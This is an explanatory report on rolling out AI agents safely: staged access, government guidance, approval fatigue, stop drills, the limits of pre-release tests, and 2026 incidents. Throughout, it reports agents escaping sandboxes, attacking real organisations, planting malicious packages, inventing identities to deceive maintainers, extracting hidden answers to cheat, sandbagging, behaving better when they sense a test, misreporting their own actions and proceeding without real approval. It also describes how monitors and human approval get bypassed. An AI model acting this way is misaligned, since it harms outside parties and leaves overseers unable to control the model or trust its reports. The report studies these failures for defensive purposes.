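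The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

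This supports staged release, since the limited stage revealed failures that the tests had missed. But the evidence is the developer's own account, which gives no count of sessions or incidents. The limited stage also had effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The post leaked only a training technique, but closing it would have been just as late if the model had posted customer records.

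### The joint guidance

The main official statement of this view is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate with the US NSA and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups:

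| Risk group | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or somebody else uses its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, and can then change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, and keeps using them after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
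| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Faults spread among connected agents and tools | Agents keep passing each other vague tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their scattered logs don't show which of them made the mistake |

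The first example shows why access reviews have to continue after launch. The organisation checked the purchasing agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents later came to rely on the purchasing agent's output, so a compromise would do more harm than anyone had considered during that check.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since using a simpler solution or dropping the task may carry less risk.

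Where an organisation does use an agent, they recommend increasing its access and independence in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. They reason that an agent's risk depends heavily on its permissions, so a gradual approach limits the initial risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations.

It is unclear how far an agent could progress under this advice. Confining an agent to low-risk tasks leaves it little room to progress, yet the agencies also set rules for approving system resets and the deletion of critical records, which are not low-risk. The restriction is presumably temporary, since the agencies say their caution applies until security practices, evaluations and standards mature. An organisation following the guidance today could let an agent compare invoices with orders, but would have trouble justifying letting it make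 payments.

The agencies also leave each organisation to decide what counts as low risk and how much evidence is enough. The guidance uses hypothetical scenarios and doesn't compare organisations that widened access gradually with others that didn't, so it is best read as the shared judgement of six experienced agencies.

### Four stages for the invoice agent

A firm that is willing to go further than the guidance might release its invoice agent in four stages. The thresholds below are illustrative.

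| Stage | Entry test | Stop condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only: the agent compares invoices with orders and reports to a clerk | It passes the test plan in an isolated copy, and the firm shows that it can cut off the agent's access | The agent tries to reach a record or address outside its task | Revoke the credential; clerks check invoices by hand |
| 2. Drafts for approval: it also prepares payments and replies, which a clerk releases | A second clerk checks 300 varied reports and finds no errors | A draft names the wrong payee, or a clerk releases a wrong draft that the firm planted as a test | Delete the drafts and return to stage 1 |
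| 3. Limited writes: it pays known suppliers up to £500 each and £2,000 a day | A second clerk checks 300 drafts and finds no errors, and the agent passes a drill in which the firm stops it mid-task | One wrong payment, or three blocked actions in a row | Revoke the payment credential, cancel queued payments, try to recover wrong ones |
| 4. Wider autonomy: it works under a higher cap, and clerks check a sample | 3,000 drafts and payments without an error, and a new round of red teaming | A wrong payment in the sample, or a failure of the monitor or logs | Restore the stage 3 limits and the last approved version |

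Before stage 2, the firm has to turn off its payment system's automatic release of small drafts, because otherwise the agent would in effect already be at stage 3.

The entry tests use a second clerk because a count of approvals might measure only how readily the first clerk approves. The person who owns the system decides when it moves up a stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent must never change its own privileges, but they recommend automatic rules that reduce its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

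The stop condition of three blocked actions has a precedent in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions so the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system hands control back to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, it ends the process.

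A cap on payments also slows the collection of evidence. Suppose the firm pays 50 small invoices each working day, averaging £200. Under the £2,000 cap, the agent can pay only ten of these a day unsupervised, so 3,000 payments would take 300 working days, well over a year. Stage 4 therefore also counts payments the agent drafts for a clerk. If it drafts the other 40 each day, the firm can collect 3,000 cases in 60 working days, or about three months. Even then, by the 3/*n* rule, the error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about one invoice a month.

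A clean record is much weaker evidence of how the agent handles attacks, because there may not have been any. After three months without an incident, the firm still knows little about how the agent would respond to a well-written malicious email, so each stage also needs new attack tests. A record of small payments to known suppliers also doesn't show that the agent can safely handle large payments or new suppliers, so the firm has to treat those as new permissions with their own entry tests.

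### Changes that require retesting

The evidence applies to the system that produced it. At least five kinds of change should send the firm back to its tests:

- A new model version can change any of the agent's behaviour, so the firm should rerun the whole test plan.
- A new tool description can change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code is the same. Microsoft advises companies to treat these descriptions as code, fix the version in use and monitor for changes.
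- A new data source brings in text from new authors. If the agent starts reading a shared folder, the firm should plant hostile instructions in a test copy of that folder.
- A new memory setting can expose the agent to memory poisoning, so the firm should test whether a planted instruction survives into the next session.
- A new user group may include people who lack the authority to request what the agent can do. The firm should have a test user from that group ask for a forbidden payment.

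A supplier can also change how much supervision an agent gets. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several of its plans would use auto mode unless the user or company had chosen otherwise. A company whose safety case relied on people approving each command would have needed to notice the change. Administrators can lock the mode for the whole organisation, which is sensible whichever mode they prefer.

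While the tests are running, the agent can return to the previous stage, but frequent changes could keep it there. A firm that adopted a new model every two months would never collect three months of evidence on any of them. It could shorten the wait by having each new model process old invoices in a test copy of the system and comparing the results with what the clerks did. The firm would still need some time in live use, because old invoices don't include problems that haven't come up before.

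### How well people supervise

In stage 2, a clerk's approval is the main protection against a wrong payment. This is the weakest part of the staged approach, because human approval was the safeguard that Microsoft's red team bypassed most consistently. The team wore people down with requests, manipulated agents into not asking for approval, and divided harmful actions into small steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several tests, a malicious input led to serious harm, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after someone had started the agent.

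Figures from Claude Code suggest why approval fails so often. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and then 97% in August 2026. Most requests are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make the same complaint about approval at Cursor, another maker of coding agents: after enough prompts, people stop reading carefully.

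Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

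People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands. If the firm's clerks were no more careful than these testers, and the agent drafted ten wrong payments a month, the clerks would catch one or two.

The testers may well have been less careful than clerks would be, since mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. But the firm doesn't have to rely on this study, because it can plant wrong drafts among the real ones, as the stage 2 stop condition requires, and measure how many its own clerks catch.

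The classifier also can't completely replace human review. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

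### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

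The rise in interruptions suggests that people were paying attention, but not that they were catching dangerous actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The users were also mostly programmers, who can test the agent's output before releasing it, whereas a clerk can't test a payment in the same way.

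Supervision may also be less common on more complex tasks. In a sample of tool calls made by other companies' agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. A person watching an agent can intervene only if they have time to react, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

This suggests that people should watch the agent's reversible actions and approve the rest in advance. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent would need approval for eight of every 1,000 actions. However, Claude classified each call in isolation, and almost half the calls were in software engineering. An agent that pays suppliers would take irreversible actions far more often.

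Microsoft recommends such tiers, with stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse or could do more damage. The invoice agent could read invoices and prepare drafts freely, and make small payments within its cap. A larger payment would need one clerk's approval. A change to a supplier's bank details would need a clerk to ring the supplier on a number already in the firm's records, not one from the email.

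Requests should be fewer, but they also have to make clear what people are agreeing to, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Microsoft's testers warn against relying on the agent's own description, which can make a harmful action sound routine. A clerk learns very little from a request to "update supplier details so the invoice can be paid". Software could write the request from the tool call instead, such as "Replace the bank account for this supplier with a new one, taken from an email received today." Microsoft also recommends splitting combined actions into their parts before asking for approval, and watching for unusual numbers of requests.

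A system's designers or operators, rather than the model, should decide when it must ask for human approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. They also say that any request to delete logs should wait for a person's approval. In their scenario, where an agent patched an organisation's computers and wiped its firewall logs, that rule would have held the deletion for review.

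US government officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, reported by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let agents work and report back, with narrow privileges and continuous monitoring.

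Some of this disagreement may be about words, since a person who watches an agent and can stop it is arguably in the loop. The experiment with paid testers supports Rojas's case against requiring approval for every step, because a tired reviewer adds little protection. But his alternative depends on the agent's privileges really being narrow and on someone being able to stop it in time.

### Drills for stopping an agent

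Stopping an agent may not stop everything it has started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that a payment may still go through if the agent has already sent the instruction to another system. It also cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the agents' links to the computers running their models, as well as stopping the agents' processes.

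Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations give agents no system access until the agents pass a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The drill should cover agents working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. In the July incident at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

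Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes how a drill might run. For the invoice agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. In a test copy of the system, a clerk asks the agent for several harmless changes. They include a payment that waits in a queue, an email due to go out later, and a task that the agent passes to a second agent.
2. Halfway through, the clerk withdraws permission.
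3. Someone else checks the payment system, the mail server and the second agent directly. The payment and email must not have gone out, the second agent must have stopped, and both agents' credentials must no longer work.
4. The same person checks that the logs recorded all of this.

The third step matters most, because the agent's own screen may show that it has stopped while the queue is still running. Tsipursky would expand an agent's access only after the agent passes, and would repair the system if it fails.

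The drill also needs a time limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, which is about military systems, proposes that people must be able to stop an action within the time the mission requires. The firm can base its limit on the loss it would accept. If an agent makes 40 payments an hour, each of £500, and takes three minutes to stop, it could make two more payments, worth £1,000 in total.

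Passing a stop drill is most convincing if the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. An agent that obeys a request to stop in a drill might not obey during a long task that it is trying hard to finish. OpenAI's long-horizon model was in that situation when it got past the sandbox. Revoking the agent's credential works in either case, provided it can't obtain another one.

Restarting agents after an incident also needs rules. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports guidance that the three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Under the guidance, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before they restart any agent. They should resume training or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

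Stopping an agent can cause harm if other work depends on it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this problem and the question of whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT should have the authority to stop the agent. The firm should decide this before stage 1, and name a deputy for evenings and weekends. It should also have its clerks process some invoices by hand every month, because if they forget how, the firm may hesitate to stop the agent when it needs to.

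## Whether tests before deployment show what a model can do

Every approach described so far relies on tests. A firm that restricts its agent's access has to test the restrictions, and a firm that widens access in stages uses tests to decide when to grant more. People disagree about how far to trust the results. Sceptics point out that a model may be able to do something it failed to do in a test, and that it may behave badly in use even if it behaved well when tested.

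Recent work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. AISI published these results on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. A security team that relied on Sol's failures would have had outdated information by early September, and might not have known it until December.

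AISI may have been right about Sol, and the next model may have been better. But testers can also be wrong about the model they are testing. They may fail to draw out its full ability, or use a harness unlike the deployed one. The model may recognise that it is being tested, or the tasks may be too short or too few to support the conclusion.

### Weak elicitation

Testers usually limit how much computing an agent may use on a task. AISI found that raising this limit changes how capable agents appear, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

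The Zero Energy runs suggest how much a time limit could change a test's result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median successful run as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A tester who stopped every GPT-6 Astra run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. A tester who stopped them after eight hours might have concluded that the model couldn't succeed at all.

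AISI describes the results, even those from successful runs, as the models' minimum capabilities. It says that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve them.

Testers can also make a model look more capable than it is. A mistake in the simulated network's router let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the result is not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting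 points, one inside the network and one outside.

### A harness unlike the deployed one

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, tested the model under two harnesses and published both scores the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

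The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings turned on. Anyone who had taken the leaderboard as a measure of ability would have concluded that the game was beyond current models.

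Both of Astra's scores are correct. A score from a common harness is more useful for comparing models, while one from the deployer's own harness better predicts how the model will perform there. Many reports of Astra's launch mistakenly compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

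A model's behaviour also depends on its harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and get the user's approval.

| Unauthorised transactions | Without the policy | With the policy |
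|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For Sol, the policy made about as much difference as switching to Astra. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary office work, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble. But they do show that a published rate for unauthorised payments may not apply to an invoice agent with different instructions, so a firm has to run the test again with its own instructions.

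### Models that recognise the test

A model often has clues that it is in a test, such as invented company names or a mailbox with only six messages. If it behaves better when it notices these clues, the test will make it look safer than it is. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers.

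In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured a rise in evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Newer models show much higher rates in some tests. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before release, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5's rate at the same high setting was 27.7%.

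Astra behaved well in those tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But because Apollo had only three days for testing and the level of awareness was high, it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

A simple calculation shows when awareness ruins a test. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and always behaves well in those. In the others, it misbehaves at its true rate *r*. The testers will then observe a rate of

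*f* = (1 − *a*) × *r*, so *r* = *f* / (1 − *a*).

If the model recognises half of the tests, its true rate is twice the observed one. Astra's 0.17% in the labelling task would then become about 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%. But if it recognised 99% of the tests, the true rate could be 17%. The same calculation applies when tests find no failures. If a model recognises half of 300 clean runs, only 150 are informative, and the highest failure rate not ruled out rises from 1% to 2%.

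Nobody knows *a*, because the chain of thought shows only the awareness that the model writes down, and Astra has more control over what it writes than its predecessors had. OpenAI gave models problems together with instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever (1.7%). When told to think about something other than the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

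It is hard to remove the clues that reveal where an agent is running. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a staff member.

OpenAI points out that awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it would in use, because the model may act carelessly if it thinks it is in a toy environment.

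#### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without alerting even monitors built to detect it.

This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so of its own accord. OpenAI also found no sign that the model could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside text about something else. The company infers that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Even so, Astra's ability to sandbag weakens any claim that rests on a low score alone. Testers can no longer assume that a model that failed was trying, so they need supporting evidence, such as results on related tasks or the model's behaviour in use.

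### Tasks that are too short or too few

METR tried to estimate a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated reward hacking, which it called cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

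| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard practice is to count a run as a failure if the model cheated, which assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Counting these runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although a team worried about hacking may well care that it found a way to cheat. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. That is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of continuous work.

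METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions. AISI also found cheating in all of its own evaluations of hacking ability.

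A few test runs are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which is enough to show that it has the ability and that its true success rate is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. If it had failed all 12, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22% at the same confidence level, and an attacker can try more than 12 times.

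The choice of test cases matters as well as their number. In OpenAI's own automated tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, which implies that an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. When Gray Swan tested Astra with attacks collected from its public contests, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Both sets of tests suggest that Astra is the more robust model, but a firm that relied on OpenAI's figure would have estimated its risk at about a third of the rate in Gray Swan's tests.

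### Opposite results from two scope tests

Two tests asked whether Astra stays within its assigned task, and they ranked it and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders.

OpenAI built one such test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which a model proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden string of text. OpenAI then planted a second copy of the string in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden service 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately.

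AISI built the other test from recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It gave the model a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet by writing its responses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra invented false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block such behaviour, so the figures don't show how often the product would complete an attack.

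A team that read only OpenAI's test would have judged Astra much the safer model, but would have concluded the opposite from AISI's test alone. Both results could be accurate for the situations tested. OpenAI's test involves two planted services, and the company says that a rate of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary. AISI's test has a wider range of targets and gives the model more opportunities to deceive people.

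The wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra attacked. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for AISI's test, possibly because it covers a different version of the test or counts attacks differently. It reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs. A deployer should therefore state what is off-limits, which takes almost no effort, but can't rely on this to prevent every attack.

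Astra asked for permission in 81% of a subset of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead as if a person had agreed, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A harness that runs unattended should block an action when nobody is available to approve it.

The main doubt about AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. The finding is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that no real person is affected. However, in real incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, other developers' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. If a model is bad at distinguishing real targets from simulated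 ones, its belief that a target is fake offers little protection.

### Decisions that tests have changed

Despite these weaknesses, developers do act on test results, and sometimes give up a planned release because of them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done.

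Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the behaviour behind the pause. The model carried on with tasks without asking the user, relied on external tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. It had also become better at finishing hard tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. A deployer who looked only at how many tasks the model completed would probably have preferred it to its predecessor.

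This is good evidence that tests can stop a release, but it can't show that the tests predicted how the model would have behaved with customers, because no customer got it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, with stricter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports.

A bad test result is easier to act on than a good one. If a model goes outside its scope in a realistic test, the developer has a reason to hold it back, whatever the exact rate. A good result might mean that the model is safe, or that the test missed the problem. METR made a similar point about Sol, saying it was reassured that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because worse tendencies would probably have been found too. METR might be more worried if later models showed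 far fewer signs of this behaviour, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### What a security team can write down

A test result shows how a particular model version performed on particular tasks in a particular harness. The team's test plan already includes the date, versions and number of runs. The team should also record the budget, which safeguards were on, and any signs that the model recognised that it was being tested.

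| Result | An entry it supports | An entry that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy | Did not break into this network with this harness and budget | Cannot break into a hardened network |
| GPT-6 Astra never attacked OpenAI's planted services | No attack on two forbidden services during very hard hacking tasks | Stays within its authorised scope |
| GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs | Can attack out-of-scope targets, and sometimes did so in simulation with classifiers off | Will attack outsiders in 29% of our tasks |
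| METR obtained three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol | No robust estimate | Can work alone for 11 hours |

The supported entries are useful even when they are narrow, because the team can use them to see where it needs another safeguard. If the record shows only that Astra left two services alone, the firm still has to block the invoice agent's route to everything else.

A developer or deployer can check whether tests predict behaviour in use by writing down a predicted rate before launch, measuring the rate in use, and comparing the two. OpenAI has done the first step, using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It had Astra redo the last turn of each task and used another model to imitate the tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 (0.135%) for Sol. Astra's rate of test awareness was 9.6%,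 much lower than in Apollo's tests but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations.

If the prediction is right, another 54,000 real tasks should produce about 34 serious flags, and chance would rarely take the count outside 23 to 46. A count near 73 would mean that the simulation had missed something. A count near 34 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI's monitor relies on the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less than Sol's did. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor did not detect. Separately counting what the agents actually changed, using system logs, would help to settle this.

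The firm with the invoice agent can run the same comparison. If the agent misread 2% of invoices in testing, the firm should expect about ten errors in the next 500 live invoices, and anything from 4 to 17 would be consistent with the test. Thirty errors would show that the test invoices were too easy or too unlike the real ones. If the firm repeats this with each new version and finds that the versions that do better in testing also do better in use, it will have good reason to trust its tests on ordinary errors.

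This works much less well for rare and serious harms. To confirm a predicted rate of one wrong payment in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 payments without an error. At 1,000 invoices a month, that would take two and a half years, and the firm would almost certainly have changed the model by then.

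## Whether a list of permissions shows what an agent can reach

A permission inventory records the access people meant an agent to have. Those who favour restricting access before taking other measures argue that a thorough inventory is enough, since an agent can't use a connection that doesn't exist. Sceptics reply that a capable agent may find access nobody listed, and that the people who wrote the list may be slow to learn of it.

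The incidents of 2026 are a fair test of this dispute, because agents reached systems they had no permission to enter and several of the organisations running them published detailed accounts. Some operators had left access open by accident. Others assumed that their isolation would hold, and the agents got through it. A reviewer can find open access by testing for it, but to judge whether isolation will hold, the reviewer also has to know how good the agent is at breaking through it.

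### Access that was open but not intended

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the clearest case. In these tests, Claude had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines, which belonged to Anthropic's testing partner Irregular, were connected to the live internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection.

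The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. In six of them, it had broken into the real systems of three organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get into more of the company's infrastructure.
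- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Network access was wrongly listed here as "none" instead of "open internet". Trying to connect to an outside address from one of the machines would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic accepts that checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped. It found the incidents only by reading old transcripts, after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own agents. The earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

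Claude used basic techniques, so the danger of an open connection was clear without a precise measure of its hacking ability. How far each attack went depended on how the model responded to signs that its targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a live system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic hopes that newer models behave better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

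The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

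An inventory listing "internet access: yes" would have been accurate, but it would have specified no limit. The agents could reach any site, though they needed only a few download sites. The entry would also have reflected an outdated judgement, since AISI had deemed open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this quickly enough as models improved. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

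These runs also show that an access list alone is a poor guide to risk. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models had the same internet access but took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The count of nine runs may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself. Even so, replacing one of the other models with Mythos 5 would have changed the risk while the access list stayed the same.

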